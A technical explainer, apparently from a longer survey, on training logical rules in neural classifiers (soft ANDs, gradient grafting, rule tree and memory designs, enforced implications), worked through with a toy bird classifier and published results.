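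P(v) = 1 / (1 − log v).

In the example, v is 0.9^100, or about 0.000027, and its natural logarithm is −10.54. The output is therefore 1/11.54, or about 0.087. The derivative of P with respect to v is P²/v, and multiplying it by the old derivative gives

(0.087² / 0.9^100) × 0.9^99 = 0.087² / 0.9 ≈ 0.008.

This is about 280 times the original derivative. With 1,000 components, the new derivative is still about 0.0001, while the original has 45 zeros after the decimal point.

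The projection distorts values between 0 and 1. For instance, it turns a product of 0.1 into 0.30. This does little harm in RRL, which uses the soft version only to find weights and makes its predictions with exact rules.

### Turning the AND into a matrix multiplication

The formula 1 − w(1 − h) also takes a lot of computation. Each factor depends on both a weight and a component value, so a straightforward program has to compute every combination before it can multiply the factors. For 32 photographs, 1,000 components and 1,000 candidate rules, that makes 32 million intermediate numbers.

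RRL's later version replaces the factors with penalties. A component's penalty is a number that depends only on how absent it is, multiplied by a number that depends only on its weight:

penalty = G(1 − h) × G(w), where G(x) = 1 − 1/(1 − (αx)^β).

The rule's value is 1/(1 + S)^γ, where S is the sum of the penalties and α, β and γ are constants. Because each penalty is a product, matrix multiplication can add them up for all photographs and rules at once. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this was faster and used much less memory.

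G(0) is 0, so a component adds no penalty if it is fully present or has a weight of 0. With α = 0.9, β = 3 and γ = 3, one of the recommended settings, G(1) is about −2.69, so an absent component with a weight of 1 adds a penalty of 7.2. This lowers the rule's value to 0.002.

In Wang and colleagues' worked example, photograph 1 has a yellow bill and a striped wing but no hooked bill. One candidate rule gives yellow bill, hooked bill and striped wing the weights 0.6, 0.1 and 0.7. The low weight on hooked bill makes the penalty for its absence tiny, so the rule's value is 0.994. Another candidate gives the same features the weights 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1. Hooked bill now has a high weight, so its absence lowers the value to 0.147. Rounding the weights at 0.5 turns the first candidate into "yellow bill AND striped wing", which is true of the photograph, and the second into "hooked bill", which is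 false.

### Gradient grafting

Rounding the soft model's weights after training can change a rule completely. Suppose ten components are absent from a photograph and each has a weight of 0.4. With the plain product, the rule's value is 0.6^10, or about 0.006, so the soft model correctly evaluates the rule as false. Rounding changes all ten weights to 0, which leaves the rule with no conditions, and an AND with no conditions is true of every bird.

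Gradient grafting uses the rounded model throughout training. RRL runs two models with the same underlying weights. The discrete model rounds the weights and applies exact logic, while the continuous model uses them unrounded. RRL computes the error from the discrete model's output and backpropagates through the continuous model to update the weights.

Photograph 4, which shows a yellow bill and a plain wing, illustrates one training step. The rule in this example gives yellow bill a weight of 0.8, striped wing 0.45 and everything else 0. To keep the arithmetic short, the twin uses the plain product, and the error is half the squared difference between the output and the right answer.

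1. Round the weights and run the discrete model. The rule is now just "yellow bill", so it fires and outputs 1. The right answer is 0, because the bird is not species A.
2. Run the continuous twin. The factor for yellow bill is 1 and the factor for striped wing is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, so the twin outputs 0.55.
3. Compute the derivative of the error at the discrete output. It is 1 − 0 = 1.
4. Attach this derivative to the twin's output, in place of the twin's own derivative of 0.55. This replacement is the graft.
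5. Follow the twin back to its weights. Its output falls by 1 for each unit of striped-wing weight, so the combined derivative is 1 × (−1) = −1.
6. Update the weight. With a step size of 0.1, it becomes 0.45 − 0.1 × (−1) = 0.55.

On the next pass, 0.55 rounds to 1, so the rule becomes "yellow bill AND striped wing" and no longer fires on photograph 4.

The grafted derivative is not the true gradient of either model, and it is a useful guide only while the two models' outputs stay close. In a network with several logical layers, the outputs diverge because each continuous layer passes its inexact values to the next. Wang and colleagues address this by feeding every continuous layer the exact outputs of the discrete layer before it and grafting the gradient at each layer. A four-layer RRL didn't train properly with a single graft at the end. When the gradient was grafted at every layer, three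 layers reached a lower training error than one or two on both data sets tested.

Grafting also works when the inputs are learned components instead of columns in a table. *Neurosymbolic Framework for Concept-Driven Logical Reasoning in Skeleton-Based Human Action Recognition* (2026) puts a grafted rule layer on top of learned concepts, so training on errors in the predicted action can also improve the concept detectors.

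### Why straight-through estimation fails in RRL

Straight-through estimation is an older and simpler way to train through a rounding step. The forward pass uses the rounded weights. The backward pass treats rounding as if it had a slope of 1 and computes all other derivatives at the rounded values.

In RRL, those derivatives are nearly always 0. Suppose a rounded rule requires a yellow bill and a hooked bill, and photograph 5 shows neither. Each condition then has a factor of 0. The derivative for one weight includes the other condition's factor, so both derivatives are 0, and this photograph doesn't lead training to drop either condition even if the bird belongs to species A. The same rule with unrounded weights of 0.7 and 0.6 has factors of 0.3 and 0.4, which give derivatives of −0.4 and −0.3. The matrix version of RRL doesn't help, because its derivatives are also close to 0 at rounded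 values. When Wang and colleagues trained RRL with straight-through estimation, it failed to converge.

The method can work with a different AND. Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, built an exact AND from a weighted sum. Its inputs are 0 or 1, a positive weight requires a component, and a negative weight forbids it. The score is

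the weighted sum of the inputs − the sum of the positive weights + 1,

and the rule fires only if the score is exactly 1. For Rule 1, the weights might be 2 for yellow bill, 1.5 for striped wing and −1 for red crown. Photograph 1 then scores 3.5 − 3.5 + 1 = 1 and fires. The red crown in photograph 2 lowers the score to 0, and the plain wing in photograph 4 lowers it to −0.5.

Here the weights keep their full precision and only the output is rounded. Each unmet condition lowers the score independently of the others, so a single zero can't make every derivative zero. However, Qiao and colleagues block the gradient for scores below 0, which worked better in their experiments.

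Another option is to change the values that stand for true and false. *Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators* (Wei and Zhu, 2024) uses +1 and −1 and computes AND as the minimum of its inputs. If several inputs tie for the minimum, they share the derivative equally. In photograph 5, both missing bill features have the value −1, so each gets a derivative of one half, whereas RRL's product gives each a derivative of 0.

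*What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) lists annealing as an alternative to both methods. Annealing starts with a smooth model and gradually sharpens it into an exact one during training.

### How well RRL performed

Wang and colleagues compared RRL with 14 other classifiers on 14 data sets, using the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of positive cases it finds. RRL had the best average rank, 2.50, ahead of XGBoost (3.50) and LightGBM (3.86), which each combine hundreds of decision trees. C4.5, a classic single decision tree, averaged 11.57. RRL scored significantly higher than every interpretable competitor on nine data sets. They don't claim a significant advantage over XGBoost or LightGBM.

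RRL can produce short models. One model with six rules predicts which patients with mild cognitive impairment will develop Alzheimer's disease, with an F1 score of 0.87. One of its rules combines a high reading on a brain scan with a small entorhinal cortex. A rule that fires doesn't determine the class by itself, though, because RRL's last layer adds up the weighted outputs of all the rules.

RRL, the design that spread its answer over many nodes in the tic-tac-toe test, fared less well in later comparisons of size. Perreault and colleagues followed RRL's own tuning instructions and got an average of 314 rules for tic-tac-toe, where eight are enough. On census data about income, the average was 2,855 rules, which is too many for a person to read even if every AND is exact.

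### Learned negation

Rule 1 requires the red crown to be absent. A network with only AND and OR can't express this, because switching a component on can never make a true rule false. RRL works around this by supplying each yes-or-no feature twice, once as it is and once reversed, which doubles the number of weights.

Wei and Zhu's Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators (RNS) learns negation as part of the rule. Because true is +1 and false is −1, multiplying a value by −1 negates it. Each connection from a component to a rule has one weight whose sign determines whether to negate the component and another whose sign determines whether to include it. Each node also has a weight whose sign makes it an AND or an OR. RNS learns all these signs through straight-through training. *A Logical-Rule Autoencoder for Interpretable Recommendations* (2026) uses a single signed weight for both inclusion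 and negation, and combines it with RRL's matrix version and gradient grafting.

Wei and Zhu checked whether RNS could recover rules that they already knew. They generated 50,000 examples with three yes-or-no features, x1, x2 and x3, and labeled them with one of four formulas:

| True formula | What RNS learned |
|---|---|
| (x1 OR x2) AND NOT x3 | x1 AND NOT x3; x2 AND NOT x3 |
| x1 OR (NOT x2 AND NOT x3) | NOT x2 AND NOT x3; x1 |
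| x1 AND NOT x2 AND x3 | the same formula |
| x1 OR NOT x2 OR NOT x3 | the same formula |

The first two results list separate rules, any one of which is enough, so all four are correct. RRL recovered none of the formulas, which isn't surprising for standard RRL because every formula contains a negation. A version with reversed inputs is a fairer comparison. It found "x1 AND NOT x2 AND x3", but it also produced two unnecessary rules.

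The test is easy because three yes-or-no features allow only eight different inputs and the labels contained no errors. Picking three literals out of hundreds of noisy detectors is much harder.

On 13 real data sets, RNS had an average rank of 1.77 among 26 methods, against 4.62 for RRL. Their average normalized scores were much closer, at 0.857 and 0.851. The comparison on chess endgames is also doubtful, because Wei and Zhu give RRL a score of 79.66%, while Wang and colleagues had reported 89.73%. RNS scored 81.19%, which is higher than only the first of these figures.

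### Unobserved features and missing values

So far, we have assumed that the components contain all the relevant evidence. But species A might differ from a similar species in leg color, which none of the five components detects. Rule 1 would then fire on some birds of the other species, and no choice of weights could prevent it.

The Neural Logic Networks of Perreault and colleagues allow for this with a bias. They use the product AND with a single weight between −1 and 1 for each component. A positive weight gives the factor from RRL's formula, and a negative weight of size w gives 1 − wh, which falls when the component is present. They multiply the product by a bias a, the probability that all unobserved conditions hold when the observed ones do.

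Suppose a bird scores 0.9 for yellow bill, 0.8 for striped wing and 0.1 for red crown. With weights of 1, 1 and −1, the factors are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, and their product is about 0.65. If a is 0.7, the rule's value drops to about 0.45.

After training, Perreault and colleagues set the bias to the share of the rule's covered examples that belong to the class. The bias therefore measures how reliable the rule was on the training data, but it doesn't identify what is missing. A bias of 0.7 could come from an undetected leg color or from wrong labels.

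The OR that combines the rules has its own bias, which is the probability that the class is present when no rule fires. The toy classifier simply answers "not A" for photograph 5, but an OR bias of 0.2 would give species A a probability of 20%.

A feature that is normally available may be missing for one example. Neural Logic Networks treat "missing" as an extra possible value and learn a separate weight for it in each rule. The weight estimates the probability that the missing value would have satisfied the rule. This works only if the input is marked as missing. A bill detector that outputs 0.1 for a hidden bill doesn't mark it as missing, but the bird classifier could use "bill visible" to do so.

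These networks are more precise but harder to train. They use the plain product, so their gradients vanish, and after each pass through the data the training program has to restart rules that have stopped learning. Rounding is also slow, because the program tests the weights one at a time and keeps whichever rounded value gives the lower error.

The results depend on whether a short set of rules exists. On monk2, an artificial data set generated from 15 known rules, Neural Logic Networks recovered about half of the rules and RRL recovered none, but RRL had the higher F1 score, 95% to 79%. On the income data, where no exact rules are known, the F1 scores were 80% for RRL and 65% for Neural Logic Networks.

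More than one set of rules can achieve perfect accuracy. One tic-tac-toe network learned the expected rules for rows and columns, but for the two diagonals it learned that × wins if a diagonal contains no ○. Both versions give the same answers on the finished boards in the data.

### A weighted score that resembles an AND

*Towards White Box Deep Learning* (Satkiewicz, 2024) takes a looser approach. It defines a "semantic feature" as a base pattern plus a set of permitted variations, such as a pen stroke and slightly rotated or shifted copies of it. The feature's score is the input's best match with any variation. For logical features, the match is a weighted sum of the inputs.

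Satkiewicz expresses "(A OR B) AND NOT C AND NOT D" with two variations, [1, 0, −1, −1] and [0, 1, −1, −1]. If all inputs are 0 or 1, the score is 1 when the sentence is true and 0 or less when it is false.

In the actual network, the inputs are match scores with no upper limit. In the input [3, 0, 1, 0], A is strongly present, but the forbidden C is present too. The first variation gives 3 − 1 = 2 and the second gives −1, so the feature's score is 2. The input [1, 0, 0, 0] satisfies the sentence but scores only 1, so no threshold can accept it and reject [3, 0, 1, 0]. Strong evidence for one component has made up for a failed condition, as with the weighted sums of bird features. Qiao and colleagues' weighted sum avoids the problem by taking only inputs of 0 or 1 and deriving its threshold from the weights.

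Satkiewicz used two logical features in a network of about 5,000 parameters that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s. The feature for "3" ended up with a weight of 1.07 for one of the shapes associated with a 3 and weights between −0.71 and −0.81 for the four shapes associated with a 5. The weights are easy to read, but Satkiewicz set their signs in advance, and training changed only their sizes.

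The network classified about 99.5% of ordinary test images correctly. It was about 92% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that search for small pixel changes to fool a model. Each pixel could change by up to 30% of its full range. Networks usually need training on attacked images to withstand this, but Satkiewicz's network was not trained on any.

The logical layer contributes little to the network's resistance to attack. In Satkiewicz's tests, most of the resistance came from the first layer, which sorts pixels into dark, bright and undecided and raised accuracy under attack from 0% to about 86%. The next layer, which looks at each pixel's surroundings, added about six percentage points. Training with random noise was also essential and accounted for about 62 points. An ordinary weighted sum with suitable starting weights could replace the logical layer. Satkiewicz made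 that replacement in a version for all ten digits, and the network still classified about 80% of attacked images correctly.

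## Choosing how the model stores and combines its rules

A trainable AND produces single rules, but the builder still has to decide where the model stores them and what happens when several rules fire, or none. The toy classifier has a fixed list of two rules and predicts species A if either one fires. Few published image models work this way. Most put a weighted sum or another neural network between the rules and the label.

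Photograph 3, which shows all five components, is a good test of what this changes. The toy classifier assigns it to species A by Rule 2 (hooked bill AND striped wing). The weights in the bird examples below are invented.

### One path through a tree

A decision tree tests one component at a time, and each result determines the next test. The toy classifier fits into a tree with four tests:

1. Striped wing? If no, the answer is "not A".
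2. Hooked bill? If yes, the answer is A.
3. Yellow bill? If no, the answer is "not A".
4. Red crown? If yes, the answer is "not A". If no, it is A.

The model classifies Photograph 3 after two tests, and a reader sees the path "striped wing AND hooked bill". Photograph 1 goes through all four tests and follows the path "striped wing AND NOT hooked bill AND yellow bill AND NOT red crown". This path is Rule 1 with the extra condition "NOT hooked bill", because only birds without a hooked bill reach the third test. Each input follows exactly one path, so two rules can never give conflicting answers, but the rules get longer.

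*Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020) builds such a tree, called ProtoTree, from prototypical parts like ProtoPNet's. At each node, an image goes right with weight exp(−d), where d is the distance between the node's prototype and the closest image patch, and left with the remaining weight. During training, every image goes both ways at every node. A leaf's weight is the product of the weights along its path, so each path is a soft AND of the product type.

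After training, the program removes leaves that spread their probability almost evenly over the species. It can then classify each image using only the path to the leaf with the largest weight. On CUB, this path led to the same species as the soft tree for 99.9% of test images. Turning right at each node where exp(−d) exceeds 0.5 matched the soft tree for 98.7%.

The pruned CUB tree has about 202 prototypes and therefore about 203 paths, roughly one per species, and the average path has 8.3 tests. Its accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes and 87.5% for the best black-box model in the comparison. ProtoTree's lead over ProtoPNet may come partly from its larger image network, which was pretrained on photographs of plants and animals. Averaging five trees raised the accuracy to 87.2%, but a reader then has to follow five paths and look at about 1,000 prototypes.

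Anyone can print the whole tree before using it. The tree can still learn shortcuts, but they are visible in the printout. For example, Nauta and colleagues found a node that separates gray catbirds from black terns by checking for a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs usually have sky or water around them.

### Weighing evidence for and against a class

In a tree, one path settles the answer. The alternative is to let all the evidence count. In 2019, Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues, in *Classification-by-Components*, gave every pair of a class and a component three learned probabilities that add up to 1. Positive reasoning (r⁺) means that the component should be present, negative reasoning (r⁻) that it should be absent, and indefinite reasoning (r⁰) that it doesn't matter. If d is the detector's output, the score of a class is

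score = sum of (d × r⁺ + (1 − d) × r⁻) / sum of (1 − r⁰),

with both sums running over all components. The score is the share of the relevant evidence that agrees with the class.

Suppose species A has r⁺ = 1 for striped wing, r⁺ = 0.5 for each of the two bill features and r⁻ = 0.5 for red crown, and everything else is indefinite. In photograph 3, the wing contributes 1, the bill features 0.5 each and the red crown 0, so the score is 2/2.5 = 0.8. Photograph 4 has a plain wing but no red crown and scores 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. If no other species scores higher, the model assigns the bird in photograph 4 to species A even though its wing isn't striped, so a component isn't required even when r⁺ = 1.

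A reader can see the full table of probabilities in advance, and it can be informative even though none of its values are discrete. With nine components for the ten handwritten digits, the model reached about 99.3% accuracy. It recognized every digit except 1 by a single matching component, and it recognized a 1 mostly by the absence of a component that looks like an 8. A follow-up, *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (2024), lets some components count more than others overall and finds that negative reasoning improves accuracy.

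### Adding up the rules that fire

The Concept Rule Learner (CRL) applies exact ANDs and ORs before adding up the evidence. *Learning Concept-Driven Logical Rules for Interpretable and Generalizable Medical Image Classification* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) first converts each detector's output to 0 or 1. Two logical layers, trained with RRL's soft AND and gradient grafting, then determine which rules fire. Each rule that fires adds a learned weight to each class's total, and the model predicts the class with the largest total.

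For photograph 3, a reader might see this:

| Fired rule | Weight for species A | Weight for species B |
|---|---|---|
| hooked bill AND striped wing | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| yellow bill AND red crown | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The model predicts species B although Rule 2 has fired, so "hooked bill AND striped wing implies species A" is false for this model. Rule 2 is instead evidence for species A, worth 2.2 points over species B. Proving an implication would require showing that the other rules that can fire at the same time never cancel those 2.2 points. This can't be done by reading Rule 2 alone, but it is possible in principle because the rules and weights are fixed before use and the inputs are only 0 or 1.

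Gao and colleagues treat the weights as part of the explanation. They show the reader which rules fired for a single image and how much each contributed, and they give the full list of rules for the whole data set. This is a fair way to explain a scoring system, but the reader has to add up the contributions, whereas the toy classifier provides sufficient conditions.

The rules made little difference to accuracy on familiar data. In classifying skin conditions as benign or malignant using 48 concepts annotated by dermatologists, CRL reached 75.95%, compared with 76.37% for a plain concept bottleneck and 73.51% for a bottleneck with binary concepts but no logical layers. In classifying five types of white blood cell, CRL reached 98.67% and the plain bottleneck 98.93%.

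The difference was much larger when the team tested the same skin models on a separate image collection:

| Model | Accuracy on new images | Drop in accuracy | F1 score on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain concept bottleneck | 62.36% | 14.01 points | 57.49% |
| Binary concepts, no logical layers | 63.77% | 9.74 points | 56.96% |
| CRL | 73.46% | 2.49 points | 63.42% |

Binary concepts alone don't explain CRL's result, since the model in the middle row has them too. Gao and colleagues attribute it to rules that stay valid from one collection to the next. The F1 scores support a more modest claim, because CRL leads the best of its six competitors by 9.2 points in accuracy but only 3.8 in F1, and its F1 fell by 12.5 points. A gap like this can arise when a model predicts the more common class too often. The test also covers only one new collection and one two-way decision, which is a narrow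 basis for a general claim about rules.

CRL's detectors had the highest concept accuracy on the original skin images, 92.8%, but their F1 score of 52.4% was below the plain bottleneck's 59.4%. When most signs are rare, a detector can be accurate by nearly always outputting "absent", and a rule that relies on ulcers is of little use if the detector misses them.

The published example rules are short and medically plausible, with ulcers, crusts and widened blood vessels pointing to malignancy. A complete list of rules could be much longer, because each logical layer has 256 nodes and the second layer can combine the outputs of the first.

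### Small gates under a weighted sum

*LogicCBMs* (Vemuri, Bellamkonda and colleagues, 2025) combines many small rules. Each logic unit takes two components, a and b, and training chooses among all 16 possible truth tables for two inputs. Each truth table has a gate that computes its value from a and b. AND is the product ab, OR is a + b − ab, exclusive OR (one or the other but not both) is a + b − 2ab, and "a implies b" is 1 − a + ab. Each unit has 16 gate weights that add up to 1. It multiplies each gate's value by its weight and outputs the largest result. A final layer adds up the units' outputs, with separate weights for each class.

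Suppose a unit that combines hooked bill and striped wing has a weight of 0.6 on AND, 0.3 on OR, and 0.1 spread over the other gates. In photograph 3, both components are present, so AND contributes the most, at 0.6. In photograph 1, only the striped wing is present, so AND contributes 0 and OR contributes the most, at 0.3. A reader would see the unit as an AND in one photograph and as an OR in the other. The unit has a fixed meaning only if nearly all of its weight is on one gate.

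If every unit settles on one gate, the total for a class is a weighted sum of single components and products of pairs, because all 16 formulas are built from a constant, a, b and the product ab. A plain concept bottleneck already has the single components, so the logic adds only the products. One layer has no unit for Rule 1, which contains three literals. Stacking layers would allow longer rules, but accuracy on CUB fell from 81.6% with one layer to 77.6% with two and 58.8% with three, though the deeper versions also had fewer units per layer.

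Vemuri and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the pairs. In the learned version, each unit had a weight for every component and kept the two with the highest weights. Random pairs worked equally well, so the team used those. Pairing components that tend to be active together was no better on birds and almost four points worse on CIFAR-100, a set of images of everyday objects. The team thinks the layer has enough redundancy for training to find useful gates among whatever pairs it gets. Random pairing makes the model easier to build but harder to interpret, because a pair's presence doesn't show that its components belong together. CUB's 312 attributes form 48,516 pairs and the model has 250 units, so any particular pair, such as hooked bill and striped wing, has about a 0.5% chance of getting a unit.

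The accuracy gains are substantial on two of the three main data sets:

| Data set | Plain concept bottleneck | Bottleneck with a small neural network on top | LogicCBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB (200 bird species) | 75.2% | 72.6% | 81.1% |
| AwA2 (50 kinds of animal) | 88.8% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 55.4% | 65.0% | 68.5% |

LogicCBM only matched the plain bottleneck, at about 85%, on a scene data set with more than 500 classes. The CUB baseline is also rather weak, since Koh and colleagues' best bottleneck had reached about 80%.

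The CUB accuracy fell sharply in two further experiments. With only eight simple gates, and without exclusive OR or implication, it dropped to 63.3%, well below that of the plain bottleneck. Increasing the weight of the concept labels in training from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced accuracy from 81.6% to 47.2%. The high accuracy therefore depends on training the detectors to match their labels only loosely, which allows more leakage.

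For misclassified birds, the team replaced 4, 8 or 10 concept values in the other models with the true ones, and half as many gate outputs in LogicCBM, since each gate combines two concepts. LogicCBM had the highest share of corrected predictions. In a second test, correcting its most misleading gate raised the probability of the right species by 0.52 on average, compared with 0.21 for correcting two concepts in the plain bottleneck. Both tests changed gate outputs directly. Someone who notices a hooked bill would want to correct "hooked bill" itself, which would change every gate that contains it, and the tests don't measure the effect of that correction.

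The argument for this design is that each gate is a nonlinear step that a person can read. The whole model is harder to read than a single gate, since the CUB model has 50,000 weights between its gates and the 200 species, not far below the plain bottleneck's 62,400. Some gates are also uninformative. For example, "mammal implies tetrapod", a gate for the class "cat", is equally true of a chair, because a chair isn't a mammal. Likewise, "yellow bill implies bill visible" is true for all 20 possible combinations of the toy components, so its gate adds the same amount to a class's total for every bird.

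### Generating a rule for each image

The models so far have fixed rules or gates and add up their outputs or follow one path. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR), which stores no rules. For each concept, DCR outputs a truth value between 0 and 1 and an embedding, a list of numbers that can hold more information about the image. For each class, one small neural network uses the embeddings to determine which concepts are relevant, and another determines which of them to negate. DCR then evaluates the resulting conjunction on the truth values, using the minimum as AND.

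For photograph 3, the networks might generate "hooked bill AND striped wing" for species A. They might also generate "yellow bill AND striped wing AND red crown", which is also true of the photograph and gives the same answer. They can reject species A by generating a false conjunction, such as "hooked bill AND NOT striped wing". Any combination of component values makes some conjunctions true and others false, so the networks can always produce either answer by generating a different rule.

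Barbiero and colleagues give an example of this in a synthetic data set, where the correct rules require all three concepts for class 1 and the absence of all three for class 0. For some test examples, the detectors reported the second and third concepts but not the first. A list of the two correct rules would not have fired, but DCR generated "NOT first AND second AND third implies class 1", when the right answer was class 0. Barbiero and colleagues count such cases in DCR's favor because the rule shows which concept values led to the mistake. That helps people find the error afterwards, but nobody could have found this rule in advance.

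To summarize the model's rules, Barbiero and colleagues collect those generated for the training data, round them to exact logic and join them with OR. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, this recovered correct rules, such as "9 and 8, or 8 and 9" for a sum of 17. DCR's accuracy was 97.4%, close to the 98.0% of the best system that had the rules of addition built in. The combined list may not match the model's exact reasoning, as they acknowledge. If DCR generates "yellow bill AND striped wing AND red crown" for photograph 3, the list also assigns photograph 2 to species A, even if DCR generated a different, false rule for that photograph.

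Later work extends the design and tests it against others. *CLMN* (2025) applies similar relevance and polarity networks to language models, and reports that a classifier based on the rules alone performs badly because it doesn't fully use the feature vectors. If the final classifier also received those vectors, the rule would no longer determine the label. In Vemuri and colleagues' test on simple scenes of geometric shapes, DCR's error rates were between 0.4% and 1.7%, while LogicCBM recovered all three underlying formulas without errors, although two of its 16 gates match the main operation in those formulas. Gao and colleagues measured 75.05% for DCR on the skin images, about a point below CRL, but only 62.23% on the new collection.

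### Selecting a rule from a memory

In *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024) argue that experts can't inspect or correct DCR's overall behavior, because DCR doesn't create its rules until it receives an input. DCR's successor, the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR), learns a fixed set of rules for each class. In every rule, each component is required, forbidden or irrelevant. A neural network called the selector gives each rule a weight that depends on the image, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of the class is the total weight of the rules that hold.

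With the toy classifier's two rules as the rulebook, photograph 3 satisfies only Rule 2. If the selector gives Rule 2 a weight of 0.8, the probability of species A is 0.8. Another photograph with the same five components might get a weight of 0.3 for Rule 2, and the prediction would then be "not A", even though the reader sees the same rules and component values.

This reverses the implication that the rulebook guarantees. If no rule holds, the probability is 0, whatever the selector does. So "species A implies Rule 1 OR Rule 2" is true of the model, and facts like this make it possible to prove things about the model before deployment. "Rule 2 implies species A" is false, because a rule that holds has no effect unless the selector gives it weight.

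Debot and colleagues prove that CMR can match any neural network's yes-or-no decisions, whatever the components are. Their proof uses a rulebook that contains one rule with no conditions, one that requires every component and one that forbids every component. The selector can always get "yes" from the rule with no conditions. It can get "no" from the rule that requires every component if at least one is absent, and otherwise from the rule that forbids every component. They present this as a strength, since missing components need not limit accuracy, but they also state that with these three rules the selector is just a proxy for the label.

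The same thing happened in training. When Debot and colleagues gave CMR a single concept for photographs of faces, "five o'clock shadow", it learned exactly these three kinds of rule for each of the labels "male", "black hair" and "wavy hair". Its accuracy stayed high, while models that had to rely on the concept got much worse. Debot and colleagues agree that the rules in this case are not meaningful.

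Their remedy is an extra training term that rewards rules for resembling the images they classify as positive. A rule's score for an image is the product of one factor per component, which is 1 if the component's role in the rule matches the image, 0 if it contradicts the image and 0.5 if it is irrelevant. For photograph 3, Rule 2 gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, while a rule that requires all five components gets 1. If the rule must also cover photograph 1, it can't require a hooked bill or a red crown, because either would give a factor of 0 for that photograph. The best shared rule is "yellow bill AND bill visible AND striped wing", which gets 0.25 for each photograph.

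That rule describes the two birds well, but it also holds for photograph 2, which isn't species A, so the selector has to reject it by choosing a rule that fails for it. The term rewards characteristic rules and leaves much of the task of distinguishing between classes to the selector.

The published rulebooks contain examples of this. For restaurant reviews, one rule for "negative" requires bad food, service that isn't good, ambience that isn't good and no mention of noise. One rule for "positive" has the same conditions except the one about ambience, so every review that satisfies the negative rule also satisfies the positive one. Of the seven rules for "negative", one has no conditions, and three can never hold because they require the food to be both good and bad.

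Rulebooks with few rules can also contain very long ones. CMR had at most 3 rules per bird species, 5 per face label, 15 per review label and 20 per digit sum. But its rule for the sooty albatross requires 19 features and forbids the other 93.

In accuracy, CMR came close to black-box networks and was far ahead of a plain bottleneck with a linear last step:

| Task | Plain linear bottleneck | CMR | Black box |
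|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels for faces | 49.0% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Restaurant reviews | 45.2% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| Sum of two digits | 0.0% | 97.3% | 83.3% |
| Ten bird species (ranking score, chance = 50) | 50.6 | 60.1 | 64.1 |

All the concept-based models received binary concept values here, which puts the linear bottleneck at a disadvantage. A stronger baseline, an ensemble of decision trees on the same concepts, scored 63.0 on the bird data, higher than CMR. DCR scored 50.0, no better than chance.

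### Comparing the designs

| Design | What is discrete | What else determines the label | Visible before deployment | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | the path, after conversion | class probabilities at the leaves | everything | about 203 paths with 8.3 tests on average |
| Classification-by-Components | nothing | the reasoning probabilities | everything, as a table of numbers | 9 components for 10 digits |
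| CRL | components and rules | a weight for each rule and class | all rules and weights | two layers of 256 nodes |
| LogicCBM | a unit's gate, if one dominates | gate weights and class weights | all gates and weights | 250 units for 200 species |
| DCR | each rule, after rounding | the networks that generate the rules | no complete list | one conjunction per image and class |
| CMR | components and rules | the selector | all rules, but not when each one applies | at most 3 to 20 rules per class |

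The weights in CRL and LogicCBM are easier to check than the selector in CMR. A weighted sum has a fixed effect, so a reader or a program can work out its result for any combination of binary components. CMR's selector takes the image as input, so two birds with identical components can get different labels because of differences between the images that the components don't capture.

A builder who wants every rule to be sufficient on its own can join the rules with OR and leave out both. The Neural Logic Networks of Perreault and colleagues come close to this design, but on the census data they scored well below RRL, which uses a weighted sum. The two models are also trained differently, so the weighted sum may not explain the whole gap. On the bird data, ProtoTree scored about five points below the best black-box model.

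Some of the extra errors a strict design makes give the builder information about its components. Debot and colleagues removed the concepts for the digits 0 and 1 from the addition task. CMR still reached 94.7% accuracy, while the best model that used only the remaining concepts reached 77.6%. For a 3 next to a digit without a concept, CMR's rulebook has two rules with identical conditions, one giving a sum of 3 and the other a sum of 4. The selector has to use the image to choose between them, based on whether the other digit is a 0 or a 1. A model with a plain OR of rules would have failed on these images, and the builder could have seen from the errors which concepts were missing.

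## Enforcing and learning implications between components

The toy bird classifier has two implications between components, but its detectors don't enforce them. Each detector computes its own score, so a photograph can score 0.9 for "yellow bill" and 0.3 for "bill visible". At a threshold of 0.5, the model detects a yellow bill but no visible bill. The builder can design the network to prevent such contradictions, penalize them during training, or let the model learn from data how its components are related.

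### Raising the score of the implied component

A network can be designed so that its predictions never violate an implication, as Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz showed in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (2020). Their network, C-HMCNN, predicts labels that form a hierarchy, such as "stomach" below "gastrointestinal system". Each lower label implies the one above it, so the same method works for implications between components.

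C-HMCNN first computes an ordinary score for each component. A final layer, which has no trainable weights, then sets each implied component to the highest score among itself and the components that imply it:

bill visible = max(bill visible, yellow bill, hooked bill).

If "hooked bill" scores 0.1, the new value is max(0.3, 0.9, 0.1) = 0.9. "Yellow bill" keeps its score of 0.9.

Because "bill visible" now scores at least as high as "yellow bill", it reaches the threshold whenever "yellow bill" does, so no violation can remain. The same holds for chains of implications. If "bright yellow bill" implied "yellow bill", the maximum for "bill visible" would include its own score and every score in the maximum for "yellow bill", so it could not be lower. The guarantee does not depend on the network's weights, so it also holds for photographs unlike any in the training data. With both implications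 built in, a proof about the decision rules needs to cover only 20 of the 32 combinations of components.

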